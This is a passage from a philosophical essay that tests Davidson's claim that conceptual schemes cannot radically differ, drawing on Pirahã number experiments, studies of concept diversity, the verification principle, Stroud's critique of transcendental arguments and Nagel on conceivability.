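A determined person could defend either explanation whatever the tests showed. If Tom sees the rudder post and still says "yawl", perhaps he means what Nora means and thinks the usual definition is wrong about yawls. If he says the boat is a ketch after all, perhaps he has replaced his concept with hers because she sounded so sure. Nora's tests also assume that she understands how Tom uses words like "mast" and "behind", and she could reinterpret those too. So Davidson was right that the evidence can't rule out either explanation.

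But evidence rarely forces anyone to accept a theory. A juror can always suppose that somebody planted the fingerprints. When Davidson said that good eyesight and a clear view make one reading of the "yawl" remark more plausible, he conceded that evidence can favour one side.

Nora can also check the assumptions someone adds to save a failing explanation. If Tom thinks the usual definition is wrong, he should be ready to argue about it with other sailors, whereas if he just uses the word differently, he should lose interest once they have cleared this up. Nora could suggest that she and Tom use "yawl" only for the position of the mast and "stumpy" for its height. If he then agrees with her about the position and height of the mast on every boat, there is no false belief about the boats left to find.

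*Latent Diversity in Human Concepts* (Marti, Wu and colleagues, 2023) mentions a US Supreme Court case about whether tomatoes counted as fruit or vegetables for tax purposes. In 1893 the court chose the ordinary meaning of the words over the botanical one and ruled that tomatoes were vegetables. A botanist and a grocer could agree about how tomatoes grow, what they taste like and when people eat them, and still classify them differently.

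Davidson might answer that the two descriptions of Tom record the same facts in different ways, like temperatures in Fahrenheit and Celsius. This may be true of some pairs of descriptions that remain after every test. It isn't true of the two explanations Nora started with, because Tom has to call one set of 10 boats yawls or the other, and his choice favors one explanation, whereas no temperature reading favors Fahrenheit over Celsius. Some speakers' answers may well be so mixed that neither description is better, but in clear cases one still is.

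Davidson's argument is also less relevant to people who lack a concept altogether. The two-year-old at the bus stop neither accepts nor rejects "The bus is late", so he hasn't said anything odd that an interpreter could attribute to either a false belief or a different meaning.

Davidson concluded that we could never have good grounds for thinking other people's concepts or beliefs *radically* unlike ours, though he did not deny that there are small differences. He also recommended that anyone who claims a difference, whether of concept or opinion, make the claim clearer by enlarging what the two sides share. Nora's tests follow this advice, since she and Tom have to agree about masts and rudder posts before they can find out what he means by "yawl".

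### Hopi sentences about time

A reported difference in concepts can also disappear when someone gathers better evidence. In a posthumous essay, Whorf (1950) held that Hopi language and culture conceal a metaphysics of their own. In a passage quoted in *The Hopi and Time*, he wrote that Hopi has no words or grammatical forms that refer directly to what we call time, or to the past or future. One reviewer of Malotki's *Hopi Time* noted that Whorf had presented his ideas about the language without a single Hopi sentence. Malotki printed hundreds, mainly from natural conversation, that expressed what Whorf had thought Hopi could not. The reviewer called this evidence "devastating". Helmut Gipper, in *Is There a Linguistic Relativity Principle*, also used fieldwork on the Hopi reservation to correct some of Whorf's statements about space and time.

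Someone could still defend Whorf by saying that Hopi speakers talk about days and seasons but don't think of time as something that flows. That alone would not show that they have a different concept of time. A physicist who denies that time flows has an unusual belief about time, but nobody thinks she has lost the concept. To show that Hopi speakers differ from us in more than belief, an investigator would need something like Nora's tests, such as asking speakers to explain and correct uses of the words for time.

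### A word that seemed to mean "one"

The Pirahã, a hunter-gatherer people of the Brazilian Amazon, provide better evidence. In *Numerical Cognition Without Words* (2004), Gordon described their language as having words for "one" (*hói*), "two" (*hoí*, with a rising tone) and "many". He noticed that speakers sometimes used *hói* for two or three things, and suggested that it meant "roughly one". He compared this to English speakers who ask for "a couple" of things and don't mind getting three.

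Frank, Everett and colleagues (2008), in *Number as a cognitive technology*, used spools of thread to test the translation "one, two, many". They showed six adults one spool, then added more until there were ten, asking each time how many there were. Everyone used *hói* for one spool, *hoí* for two, and either *hoí* or a third word, *baágiso*, for larger numbers. These answers fit the translation well enough. The researchers then started with ten spools and took them away one at a time, asking four adults the same question. People used *hói* for as many as six spools and *hoí* for anything from four to ten. Since *hói* could be used for six spools, it doesn't mean "one", or even "roughly one", and Frank and colleagues thought it was more like "few" or "fewer".

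Counting down served the same purpose as showing Tom the 20 new boats. When the quantities started small and grew, speakers would give the same answers whether *hói* meant "one" or "few". Daniel Everett, a linguist on the team, had already argued in 2005 that *hói* meant a small size or amount, but it took an unusual test to show how far its use could depart from "one". By then, the linguists and psychologists who studied the Pirahã had more than 50 years of combined experience with them.

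### Matching without counting

People can have a concept without having a word for it, so these results don't show whether Pirahã speakers can think about exact quantities. Gordon investigated this by laying out objects and asking people to put down the same number of batteries. Seven people took part in his study, and four men provided most of the data. Participants did well with up to two or three objects and worse with more. Their average answers were close to the right number, but the standard deviation was about 0.15 times the number of objects, so an answer for eight objects would typically be off by about one. College students do about equally well when they estimate without counting. Gordon saw this as a rare and perhaps unique case of a language determining what its speakers can think.

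Frank and colleagues repeated the matching tasks with 14 Pirahã adults, using spools and rubber balloons. In the easiest task, participants laid balloons alongside a row of spools. In a harder one, the row of spools pointed away from the participants, at right angles to the row of balloons. In another, the experimenter hid the spools behind a folder before the participants answered. In *Linguistic Relativity and Numeric Cognition* (2013), Caleb Everett reports that he and the linguist Keren Madora later gave the same three tasks to 14 other Pirahã adults.

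| Task | Correct in Frank and colleagues | Correct in Everett |
|---|---|---|
| Balloons alongside the spools | 54 of 56 | 32 of 56 |
| Spools at right angles to the balloons | 24 of 56 | 24 of 56 |
| Spools hidden | 24 of 56 | 24 of 56 |

Frank and colleagues concluded that their Pirahã participants understood that one balloon too many or too few would keep two rows from matching. On this view, number words help people keep an exact quantity in mind when they can't line the objects up, but don't create the idea of exact quantity. The researchers did not claim that the Pirahã could think of a row as having exactly eight members, because anyone can match two rows without that thought by putting one balloon next to each spool.

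The near-perfect score when matching was easy also suggests that the Pirahã did not take "the same number" to mean "about the same number". People who understood the request so loosely would have had no reason to match the rows exactly. This helps to answer a Davidson-style objection that the Pirahã had the looser meaning in mind and that most of their answers were therefore correct.

Everett's participants did much worse on the easy task, which weakens this answer. Frank and colleagues had suspected that Gordon's participants made errors on a similar task because his batteries rolled about, but Everett used spools and balloons, as Frank's team had. Everett thinks the most plausible explanation is that Madora had been teaching invented number words in the village where Frank's team worked, without the team's knowledge. Yet when Frank's team asked people there how many spools they saw, nobody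 used a new number word. Madora's lessons also included tasks with quantities, and practice at these may have helped people more than the words did. With so few participants, it is hard to know.

The Tsimane' of Bolivia offer a cleaner comparison, because people who speak the same language differ in how far they can count. According to MIT News, Edward Gibson and his colleagues compared 15 people who could count to somewhere between 6 and 20 with 15 who could count to at least 40. In the task with rows at right angles, people made exact matches only within the range they could count, and estimated beyond it. In another part of the Amazon, speakers of Awetý were found to count to exactly 20, although an earlier description of their language reported at most ten number words. They could match quantities throughout that range with high accuracy.

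These results support a difference in people's concepts, not just in their beliefs. A man who puts down seven balloons to match eight hidden spools has made a mistake, but no particular false belief explains why he and his neighbours make larger errors with larger numbers. The best explanation is that they are estimating. The difference is only in the concepts he has now, since he could learn to count.

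### Finches, whales and politicians

Marti and her colleagues tested how much people who share a language and a country differ in their concepts. They asked 1,799 people in the United States to judge similarity, half of them among ten common animals and the other half among ten American politicians. Each person was given one target and chose which member of each of 36 pairs of the others was more similar to it, for example whether a finch is more similar to a whale or a penguin. Everyone answered each question twice and guessed how many people out of 100 would agree with them.

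People gave the same answer both times in 88% of cases, so they were not choosing at random. Marti and colleagues also report that agreement between different people averaged only 50%, ranging from 33% to 62% depending on the word. These figures can't be simple rates of agreement, because when a question has two possible answers, two people picked at random will agree at least about half the time. If 70% choose the penguin, for instance, the chance that two people agree is 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. The lowest possible value is 0.5, which occurs when answers are evenly split.

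The study's main finding comes not from these figures but from a statistical model that sorts people into groups by their answers. The model is weighted toward a small number of groups, but it also treats members of a group as answering alike, apart from the inconsistency people show when they answer twice. With up to about 100 people per word, it produced 5 to 13 groups for the animals and 9 to 19 for the politicians. The chance that two people belonged to the same group was 14% to 70% for animals and 13% to 33% for politicians.

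To estimate how many groups the sample had missed, the researchers borrowed a method that ecologists use to estimate the number of unseen species. In its basic form, the estimate is

*S* + ((*n* − 1)/*n*) × *f*₁²/(2*f*₂),

where *S* is the number of groups found, *n* is the number of people, and *f*₁ and *f*₂ are the numbers of groups with one member and two members. Suppose that 100 people fall into 8 groups, of which 4 have one member and 2 have two. The estimate is 8 + 0.99 × 16/4, or about 12. If many groups have only one member, there are probably others that nobody in the sample belongs to. Using a refined version of this formula, Marti and colleagues concluded that at least 10 to 30 versions of a word's meaning exist in the population, even for common nouns.

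Another 1,000 people then said whether features such as "smart" or "majestic" applied to the same animals and politicians. The model found similar numbers of groups. Nearly everyone agreed that seals are slippery and have no feathers, and most agreed that Donald Trump is rich and not humble. People disagreed about whether seals are graceful and whether Trump is interesting.

These are probably not all differences in concepts. Two people can disagree about whether seals are graceful and still call exactly the same animals seals, which suggests that they share a concept of a seal but have different opinions about seals. They may also mean different things by "graceful", as Marti and colleagues acknowledge. The similarity questions have a related problem, since one person may compare animals by size and another by ancestry. The researchers point out that, on several theories, the features a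 person associates with something are part of her concept of it. Anyone who accepts such a theory will count 10 or more concepts of a finch. If "concept" is used more narrowly to mean a way of classifying things, the study shows that people have stable differences in how they think about finches, but not how many of them would disagree about which birds are finches.

The guesses about agreement are easier to interpret. People expected about two thirds of others to agree with them, almost regardless of how many did. Even when hardly anyone shared their answer, most thought they were in the majority. They guessed higher only for answers that nearly everyone gave. Whether the differences are in concepts or beliefs, people greatly underestimate them. Ordinary conversation rarely corrects this, because people talking about the finch at the bird table rarely need to ask whether finches are more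 like whales or penguins.

### Clear cases and borderline cases

People who share a concept may also disagree because a case is borderline. In *Two paths to variation in semantic judgments* (2025), Liu, Marjieh and colleagues used cartoon faces to try to separate this kind of disagreement from real differences in concepts. They first had 253 people adjust the mouth, eyes and other features, some to make a face as happy as possible, some as sad as possible, and some as ambiguous as possible. Each person changed one feature and the next person changed another, so the faces came to reflect many people's judgments. Another 684 people then rated 1,028 of the faces for happiness, sadness and four other emotions.

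When people rated whether a face was positive or negative overall, they disagreed most about the ambiguous faces. But when they rated how happy a face was, they disagreed more about the faces designed to look happy than about the ambiguous ones. They agreed more on how sad the happy faces were (standard deviation 0.46) than on how happy those faces were (0.59). Liu and colleagues suggest that it may be easier to agree on what a concept is not than on what it is.

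This supports the finding of Marti and her colleagues that people's judgments vary even in cases that should be clear, but it doesn't fully separate concepts from beliefs. Two people might have the same concept of happiness and disagree about a face because one thinks its wide eyes are a sign of alarm. To check for this, a researcher could ask them to explain their ratings, as Nora asked Tom, and then show them a face that differed only in its eyes.

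In all these experiments, the researchers and participants already had a lot in common. The Pirahã understood what it meant to match one row to another, and the researchers could tell from their behaviour that they were trying to do so. The people who compared finches with whales and penguins all knew what these animals were. This fits Davidson's view that we can identify a difference only against a background of agreement. But the experiments could hardly have found a difference without that background, because researchers get no results if they cannot explain a task to participants or tell whether participants are attempting it. The experiments are therefore good evidence about how we find differences in concepts, but much weaker evidence about how large those differences can be.

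## Must every difference in concepts be discoverable?

The Pirahã experiments revealed a difference in concepts because the difference affected how many balloons people put down. Perhaps other differences never affect anything an investigator could observe. Davidson's arguments suggest a dilemma for anyone who believes that some minds have concepts radically different from ours. If we could never detect such a difference, nothing would count in favour of saying that there is one, and talk of it seems empty. If we could detect it, we would have to have worked out what the others think. We would then understand their concepts, so those concepts would not be radically different from ours.

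Someone could reply that a difference in concepts can be real even if nobody could detect it. This reply rejects the detectability premise, the assumption that two thinkers differ in their concepts only if the difference could be detected. Someone could also reply that we can detect a difference without understanding it.

### From what we can judge to what makes sense

Davidson did not state the detectability premise in his 1973 address, but he seems to rely on it near the end. He says that, given how interpretation works, we could never be "in a position to judge" that other people's concepts or beliefs were radically unlike ours. This is a claim about what interpreters can find out. In the next paragraph he says that we have found "no intelligible basis" for calling schemes different, which is a claim about what makes sense and doesn't follow from the first without a further premise. For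 example, the question of whether a man poisoned his brother makes sense even if a jury may never be in a position to judge it.

In Davidson's story about the Minister of Scientific Language, the man who obeys the minister may, for all the minister knows, have changed only his words. Davidson calls "for all I know" the key phrase, but people normally say it when there is something they don't know. If the minister doesn't know whether the man's concepts have changed, then there is a fact about whether they have.

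Wang reads both halves of the address as resting on the premise that we can't verify that conceptual schemes differ. If translation fails totally, we can't verify that the others have a language, and if it fails partially, we can't verify that the failure comes from their concepts rather than their beliefs.

On a more generous reading, Davidson concluded only that people who believe there are alien conceptual schemes had failed to explain what they meant. This conclusion doesn't require the premise that conceptual differences must be detectable, but it is much weaker, because someone might later explain the idea better.

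### Discoverable by whom, and from what?

The detectability premise is vague until we say who would detect the difference and what evidence they would have. The table lists four versions, from most to least demanding. Anyone who accepts one should also accept those below it.

| Version | Two thinkers differ in their concepts only if | What this rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural | We could detect the difference from what they say and do | Differences that show only inside the head, and any that human beings could not detect |
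| Physical | We could detect it if we knew every physical fact about them | Differences that human beings could not detect even with complete evidence |
| Interpreter | Some possible interpreter could detect it | Differences hidden from every possible interpreter |
| Grounding | Some other fact about the thinkers, their history or their surroundings accounts for it | Differences between thinkers who are alike in every other way |

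An example from Christopher Peacocke challenges the behavioural version. He imagined a human body with no brain, controlled by a computer on Mars. The computer stores a list of what a typical person would do given any past history and present stimulation, and moves the body accordingly. Peacocke held that the body has no beliefs, although it behaves just as a believer would. Byrne, in *Interpretivism*, finds this verdict debatable. But if Peacocke is right, behaviour can't settle whether something has concepts, let alone which ones.

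Under the physical version, we could look inside and find no brain. Its interpreter, like the one who studied Karl, knows the position of every particle in her subject. No human could read a record of all those positions, so she must be an idealised person with more time and a better memory than anyone has. The more we idealise her, the less we learn about ourselves from the premise. If she may live for a million years and grow new senses, the physical version hardly differs from the interpreter version.

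The grounding version doesn't mention detection. Lewis asked how the facts about Karl determine what he believes, and this question doesn't assume that anyone will ever find out. This modest version still answers the complaint that talk of undetected differences is empty. If two Plutonians think differently because their brains work differently, the claim that they think differently has content even if no one can check it.

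Davidson's conclusion was about languages that we could not translate into *ours*. He needs the behavioural or the physical version of the premise to rule these out. The interpreter version would allow Plutonians whose concepts no human could understand, as long as some other being could detect how they differ from ours. But if he meant only that we could never have good grounds for calling someone's concepts radically different, he needs no version of the premise, because that claim is only about our grounds.

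### The verification principle

Someone might defend the detectability premise by appealing to the verification principle, the doctrine that a statement of fact is meaningful only if something could count as evidence for or against it. The logical positivists, centred on Vienna, made the principle famous in the 1920s and 1930s, and A. J. Ayer brought it to English readers in *Language, Truth and Logic* (1936). The principle has some appeal. Suppose a man says that everything doubled in size last night, including all the rulers, and that every law of nature changed so as to hide this. Many people suspect that he has said nothing. If nothing could count as evidence that the Plutonians' concepts differ from ours, the principle implies that the claim that they differ is meaningless too.

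Most philosophers have since given up the principle. It seems to fail its own test, because it is hard to say what would count as evidence for or against it. A defender can call it a definition of "meaningful" or a recommendation, but then others are free to reject it. Davidson complained that simply making translatability the test of a language would be a "fiat", so he could hardly support his own position by stipulating this principle too.

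The principle is also hard to defend for sentences about the past. Either Julius Caesar sneezed on his tenth birthday or he didn't, although no evidence survives either way. A defender will say that there could have been evidence, since someone could have been there and recorded it. That seems fair, but it uses "could" in a looser sense. If an observer who never existed is enough to make the sentence about Caesar meaningful, an interpreter who never existed should be enough to make a sentence about Plutonian concepts meaningful. So once we relax the principle enough to make it plausible, it supports only the interpreter version of the detectability premise.

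Nobody has managed to state the verification principle exactly, either. Ayer proposed that a statement is factual if, together with some other premises, it implies an observation that those premises don't imply alone. He later admitted that this makes every statement factual. For example, "The Absolute is lazy" was meant to be an example of nonsense, but together with the premise "If the Absolute is lazy, this is white", it implies "This is white", which the premise doesn't imply alone. Ayer tried a more complicated version in 1946, and the logician Alonzo Church showed three years later that it still counted nearly every statement as factual.

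The main difficulty is that people usually understand a sentence by understanding its words and how they fit together, before they consider what evidence there might be for it. "There are stones that nobody will ever find" is clear, although nobody could produce an example. "Some creatures have concepts that we lack" also consists of familiar words in a familiar arrangement. A lack of evidence doesn't make it unclear, though something else might.

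### Stroud's charge

If Davidson's argument needed this principle, that would be a serious weakness. Barry Stroud made an influential charge of this sort in 1968 against other philosophers' transcendental arguments. Such arguments start from something a sceptic accepts, such as that we have experiences in a certain order, and claim that this would be impossible unless something the sceptic doubts were true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transcendental Arguments* takes Immanuel Kant's work as the usual model. Kant argued that we could not be aware of the order of our own mental states unless we perceived lasting objects outside us.

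Ehring's *Transcendental Arguments* sets out step by step an argument from P. F. Strawson's *Individuals* (1959) that Stroud discussed. We think of the world as containing objects in a single system of space and time. To think this way, we must be able to recognize an object as the one we saw before, so we must have standards for doing this that we can sometimes meet. Strawson concluded that objects continue to exist when nobody perceives them.

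Suppose a woman leaves her umbrella in the hall, comes back an hour later, and finds an umbrella in the same place with the same scratch on its handle. She has met the best standards there are for calling it the same umbrella. A sceptic can agree and still say that the first umbrella might have vanished when she left and another appeared when she returned. To answer him, Strawson needs the further premise that anyone who knows the best standards have been met knows that objects continue to exist. Stroud argued that this premise relies on a version of the verification principle. Strawson could then use that principle to refute the sceptic directly, and the rest of his argument would be unnecessary.

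Stroud thought the problem was general. When a philosopher claims that something must be true for language to be possible, a sceptic can always reply that "it is enough to make language possible if we believe" it. To get from what we must believe to what is true, the philosopher needs either the verification principle or idealism, the view that how things are depends on how we think of them.

Davidson's argument has the same gap. He says charity is "forced on us" if we want to understand others. Someone following Stroud can agree that we have to treat the people we interpret as sharing most of our beliefs and concepts, and then ask why they must in fact share them. Nagel later accused Davidson of closing the gap with idealism. Stephan Körner raised a related worry about transcendental arguments. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transcendental Arguments* explains it, we can't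 show that only one conceptual scheme makes experience possible, because others we can't imagine might do so too.

In later work Stroud allowed that a more modest argument could show a belief to be invulnerable, meaning that we could never find it false, in ourselves or in others, without giving up thought altogether. This may describe charity well. No interpreter could discover that a speaker she understood was wrong about nearly everything, because she would then have no reason to think she had understood him. But Stroud did not think that an invulnerable belief has to be true. So the argument shows at most that an interpreter can't coherently say that someone she has interpreted has concepts radically unlike hers. It does not apply to creatures she has failed to interpret.

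Stroud's charge does not apply automatically to every argument of this kind. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Descartes, who could not think "I think" unless he existed. Merely believing that he existed would not be enough, since he would have to exist to believe it. Schüz (2023), in *Rehabilitating Transcendental Arguments*, adds that Stroud must first show that "we believe it" can always replace "it is true", and that this needs much more support than people usually suppose. So the question is whether something special about minds would close the gap between belief and truth for Davidson.

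### Rorty's defence

Richard Rorty replied to Stroud in *Verificationism and Transcendental Arguments*, first published in 1971. As Ehring reports, Rorty accepted that Stroud's objection defeats arguments that try to prove that something exists. But he thought the only good transcendental arguments show that a sceptic's supposed alternative to our way of talking is parasitic on it. For instance, a sceptic who proposes that we stop describing umbrellas and describe only our experiences will soon be talking about "an experience as of an umbrella with a scratch on it", which he can't explain to anyone who doesn't know what an umbrella is.

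We could give the same reply to someone who believes in alien concepts. She learned the words "concept", "belief" and "language" from people she could interpret, so her talk of Plutonian concepts depends on ordinary cases. This is true, but people often apply a word beyond the cases from which they learned it. A child learns the word "star" from stars she can see, and can later suppose that some stars are too faint for anyone to see. To show that "concept" can't be extended in this way, Rorty would need to say that it makes sense only where we can tell whether it applies, which is the verification principle again. Ehring argues that parasitism arguments against the sceptic also need this principle.

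In *The World Well Lost* (1972), Rorty gave a better reason to demand some sort of test. He argued that if we allow languages that nobody could translate, nothing stops us from attributing one to anything that gives off a variety of signals. He thought an untranslatable language was as fanciful as an invisible colour.

We can take this worry seriously without holding that every language must be one we can translate. On the grounding version of the premise, a tree has a language only if some fact about the tree makes it so. Botanists can explain what trees do without supposing that trees tell one another anything, and that is a good reason to deny that trees have a language.

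Rorty greatly admired Davidson's argument and, according to *Comment on Rorty* (Carl, 1979), called it "a transcendental argument to end all transcendental arguments". The phrase makes sense if Davidson abolished the contrast between a scheme and the world it describes, since philosophers would then have no gap between the two to bridge. But someone can think that the Plutonians have concepts we lack without believing in that contrast. She may think only that they notice and care about different things than we do.

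### Being interpretable as part of having a mind

One can defend Davidson without the verification principle by appealing to interpretationism, the view that to have a belief is to be such that the best interpretation ascribes it to you. The verification principle applies to every statement of fact, but interpretationism is only about minds. An interpretationist could therefore still think that there are stones nobody could find. Similarly, someone might hold that no joke is funny if nobody could ever be amused by it, without believing that everything else depends on us in the same way.

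On this view, the best interpretation could not leave out any belief, because a belief just is what such an interpretation would ascribe. This would close the gap that Stroud pointed out. Ludwig reads Davidson as using this kind of strategy, treating whatever an interpreter must assume to succeed as part of what it is to have beliefs and speak a language.

Davidson's own remarks fit this defence. Byrne quotes his 1986 remark that what a fully informed interpreter could know about a speaker's meanings and beliefs "is all there is to learn". In 1990 Davidson wrote that "public availability is a constitutive aspect of language", which means that a language must be accessible to others to be a language at all. In 1992 he came close to answering the charge of verificationism. He argued that what a creature's thoughts are about depends on a second creature responding both to the first and to the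 same things in the world. He stressed that the problem was not "one of verifying" what the first creature responds to, because without the second creature there would be no answer to verify.

Byrne calls the view interpretivism. In his formulation, someone believes something if and only if a suitably informed ideal interpreter would be disposed to attribute that belief to them, and we can know this by reflection alone. The interpreter can't start with a list of the person's beliefs, or the claim would be trivial. Byrne says he could find no clear argument for the view in Davidson's writings, and he raises several problems for it.

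In one of his examples, a man walking alone in a forest glimpses a rabbit in tall grass. He gives no sign of seeing it and has forgotten it by the end of the walk. He did believe that there was a rabbit ahead, since he would have said so if he had met a rabbit hunter on the path. But an interpreter who knew only what he actually did would have no reason to attribute this belief to him. We could tell her what he would have done in countless other situations, but then she would no longer be much like a field linguist, who can know only what a speaker does.

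Byrne also imagines a man with extraordinary powers of perception who believes, on overwhelming evidence, that nobody is observing him. If an interpreter observed him, however discreetly, he would notice and change his mind. So he has a belief that no observer could discover. Byrne grants that this isn't a problem for Davidson, whose interpreter could work from a full set of data without going near the man. But it suggests that a belief and our access to it are different things.

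Suppose Davidson is right that a language must be public, meaning that others must be able to know what a speaker means. The objection most relevant to alien concepts is Byrne's point that they might know this because they speak the language too. It doesn't follow that an outsider could learn it by watching. The Plutonians could understand one another perfectly, and their clicks would be as public as English, even if nobody else could ever make sense of them.

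Byrne also considers a weaker view, on which a person has every belief the ideal interpreter would attribute but may have others that the interpreter would miss. He thinks this also fails, because someone who acts just as if he sees a cup might secretly take it for an illusion. Even if the weaker view were true, it would not help with the dilemma, since it allows thoughts that no interpreter can find.

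### The omniscient interpreter

Interpretationists also have to say who the best interpreter is. If she is an idealised human, Byrne notes, no believer can have a language that humans are unable to interpret. Davidson's conclusion about untranslatable languages would then follow, but only because we had defined belief in terms of human interpreters. Davidson would need a reason to define it this way, and he uses a non-human interpreter in one of his own arguments.

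Davidson was replying to a sceptic who thinks that most of our beliefs might be false. Charity alone doesn't answer the sceptic. Sela's interpreter will find Sela mostly right by the interpreter's own standards, but the two women might share mistakes. So he imagined an interpreter who knows everything about the world. This interpreter too has to be charitable to understand Sela, and find most of her beliefs true by his standards. Since his standards are never mistaken, most of Sela's beliefs are true.

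*Summary of some responses to Donald Davidson's omniscient interpreter argument against skepticism* (Edward 2026) lists the main objections to this argument. Richard Foley and Richard Fumerton objected that it works only if an omniscient interpreter actually exists. Steven Reynolds replied that we can compare our world with a nearly identical world that contains one, and that if our beliefs are mostly true in that world, they should be mostly true in ours. Ludwig argued that a sceptic who accepts the rest of Davidson's claims can deny that an omniscient interpreter is possible.

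Whether or not it works against the sceptic, the argument is a problem for someone who wants to rule out alien concepts. An omniscient interpreter knows about every property, including those no human has thought of. If the Plutonians click about one of these, he can work out what they mean even though we can't, so their language would still be interpretable, as interpretationism requires.

Davidson could block this by adding that we can interpret anyone whom the omniscient interpreter can. Ward's (1989) reconstruction of the argument, in *Skepticism and Davidson's Omniscient Interpreter Argument*, includes the related premise that if an omniscient being makes sense to us, we must be able in principle to interpret its language. Ward considers the objection that a person who met such a being might fail to interpret it and conclude that it was not speaking. The reply is that interpretation need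 only be possible in principle, and that we can suppose the being speaks the sceptic's own language. But an omniscient being who spoke English would need many new words to say everything it knew. We might be no better placed to understand them than the sister at home who read "marru" in the interpreter's notebook.

In 1994 Davidson said he had never argued that every language is radically interpretable, only that radical interpretation of natural languages is possible. Byrne takes this to be a claim about the languages humans happen to speak, and thinks it conflicts with the omniscient interpreter argument, which seems to need more than a fact about human languages. If Davidson meant what he said in 1994, he had no objection to a language that an outsider could not learn from scratch. But then it is hard to see why, in 1973, he called the idea of a wholly untranslatable language unintelligible.

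So interpretationism gives reasonable support to the interpreter version of the detectability premise. It supports the stronger versions only if the interpreter must be human, which the idea of belief doesn't seem to require.

### Sorting stones

Another claim in the dilemma is that if we can detect a difference in concepts, we have understood the other person's concepts. Suppose that some people who live beside a river sort its stones into three baskets. They put the stones from one basket on graves, line hearths with those from another, and throw the rest back into the river. Visiting researchers number 300 stones in ink that shows only under ultraviolet light, and ask two sisters to sort them separately. Each sister puts 100 stones into each basket, and the sisters agree on 285 of the 300.

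If the sisters were sorting at random, they would agree on 100 stones on average, and on more than 130 less than once in a thousand tries. The sisters do equally well with 300 stones from a distant river that neither has visited, so they can't simply have memorised which stone goes where. The researchers weigh the stones, record their colours, test their hardness and chemistry, and listen to the sound each makes when struck. The best rule they can devise agrees with the sisters on 104 of the 300 new stones, about as often as guessing would.

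The researchers have detected a difference in concepts without understanding it. They have strong evidence that the sisters classify stones in a way the researchers do not, but no idea what the grave stones have in common.

The sisters are using a concept that recurs in many beliefs, rather than just reacting to the stones as a frog reacts to small things that move. The researchers can test this by putting a stone in a closed box and telling one of the sisters, in her own language, that it is a grave stone. She carries the box to the graves. When they tell her that another box holds neither a grave stone nor a hearth stone, she throws it in the river. The sisters also argue about the 15 stones on which they disagreed, and each changes her mind about some of them. Unlike a frog, they can think about a grave stone they can't see, deny that something is one, and draw conclusions from it.

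Davidson could accept nearly all of this. In his address he says that a language may contain predicates that match none in another language, and that we can recognize this in a particular case because speakers of both languages pick out the same objects. The researchers and the sisters both pick out stones, and they agree about which places are graves and which are hearths. He would call their difference a local breakdown in translation.

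That is a fair description, but anyone who accepts it must give up the claim that detecting a difference means understanding it. The researchers needed to share *some* concepts with the sisters to find the difference, but not the one that made the difference.

Further work might not give the researchers the sisters' concept. Suppose that after another ten years they discover that the sisters respond to a combination of forty features of a stone's surface, none of which makes any difference alone. The researchers can now program a computer to sort stones exactly as the sisters do. Like the psychologists who had a complete list of what Fido treats as a bone, they can predict where every stone will go, but they still can't see the grave stones as belonging together, or think of a stone as the sisters do.

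Suppose also that one of the researchers has a daughter who grew up by the river. At seven she sorts as well as the sisters do. She tells her parents in English that the grave stones look alike, and is surprised that they can't see it. Her parents have every reason to believe her. They now know that an English speaker can acquire the concept, but they still don't have it themselves. This counts against the idea that a concept is either intelligible to "us" or not, since it can be intelligible to one member of a family and not to the others.

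But the example can't be extended to a case where the researchers and the sisters share no concepts. If the people did nothing with the stones after sorting them, the researchers could still count how often the sisters agreed, but they would lose most of their evidence that the sorting plays a part in the sisters' thinking. If the sisters sorted things that the researchers could not pick out at all, the researchers would have no agreements to count and would see only two women moving their hands in the air. They might suspect that the movements were systematic, and a recording might even show a pattern, but they would have little reason to think that the sisters were classifying things.

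The greater the difference in concepts, the less evidence the researchers would have for it, and if the difference were total they would have almost none. Davidson was right about that much. A researcher who still says that the sisters are classifying things nobody else can pick out is making a claim about the sisters' minds that could be true, but her colleagues would be right to ask why they should believe it.

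## Could there be concepts that no human being could acquire?

The researchers by the river never learned to see the grave stones as belonging together, but a girl who grew up there did. Sela's interpreter learned "marru" in a year. Perhaps every concept is like these, and some human being could acquire it if she started young enough and had good teachers. Or perhaps some thinkers could have concepts that no human being could acquire.

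### People who stay nine

Thomas Nagel argued in chapter 6 of *The View from Nowhere* (1986) that there could be things no one like us could ever conceive. He pointed out that people with a permanent mental age of nine cannot conceive of everything that other adults can. They could not learn calculus, for instance, because they could not acquire the concepts it uses. There might also be beings who can acquire concepts that we cannot, just as we can acquire concepts that these people cannot, and those beings might conceive of things that we never could.

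Nagel was attacking the view that we could conceive of everything there is, if not now then after learning more, and without becoming much cleverer. He was not talking about things that nobody has happened to think of. Someone who has never seen snow may be unable to conceive of it falling, but she can learn. Nagel thought the view he was attacking looked "crazily self-important" for such small pieces of the universe as us, and that only a philosophical argument could lead anyone to hold it. He took Davidson to hold it.

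In *Nagel on Conceivability*, Edward (2009) sets out the argument Nagel attributed to his opponents. According to this argument, we need general ideas such as existence and truth to suppose that there is something we could never conceive. But these general ideas reach no further than our more specific ideas of the kinds of thing that can exist or be true, so the supposition makes no sense. Nagel's example of a boy whose mental age will never pass nine counts against the claim about general ideas, because the boy can correctly suppose that there are truths about numbers he will never understand.

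Edward complains that Nagel only explains why it is natural to reject this claim, which is like arguing against determinism by explaining why people believe in free will. Nagel never discusses Davidson's reason for his view, which was that we understand truth only through translation. This criticism is fair, but Davidson's reason was the weakest step in his own argument, so it doesn't seem strong enough to overturn Nagel's example.

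### Checkmate in four

Edward's other, more interesting objection is that there can be truths that a person's own language can express but that she can't grasp. For example, a child who can play chess watches a player resign and asks why. The players tell her that the opponent could have forced checkmate in four moves, and they show her how on the board, but she can't follow. She can follow such explanations when the position is simpler, but never in a case like this one. She has all the concepts she needs, since the whole explanation is about kings, moves and other things she knows.

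In *Thomas Nagel's view that Davidson is an idealist*, Edward uses the example to distinguish Davidson's claim that any true sentence of another language has a translation into ours from the claim Nagel attacked, that someone with a mind like ours could conceive of anything that exists. One can accept Davidson's claim and reject the other, because a superior being's discovery might have an English translation that no English speaker could understand.

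This means that Davidson did not hold the view Nagel attacked, but it also makes translation less important. If English could express truths that no English speaker could ever understand, being able to translate a language would not show that we can think what its speakers think.

The child's difficulty may also be only one of length. Hofweber (2018), in *Are There Ineffable Aspects of Reality?*, gives the extreme case of a complete list of distances between all the grains of sand on Earth. With about 10²⁴ grains, there are some 5 × 10⁴⁷ pairs. No one will ever think the whole list, but anyone can think each item on it. Hofweber sets such cases aside and asks what we could not think even with unlimited time and memory. He suggests that something is beyond us in principle if a creature that could think it and had mastered our language still could not convey it to us, however hard it tried.

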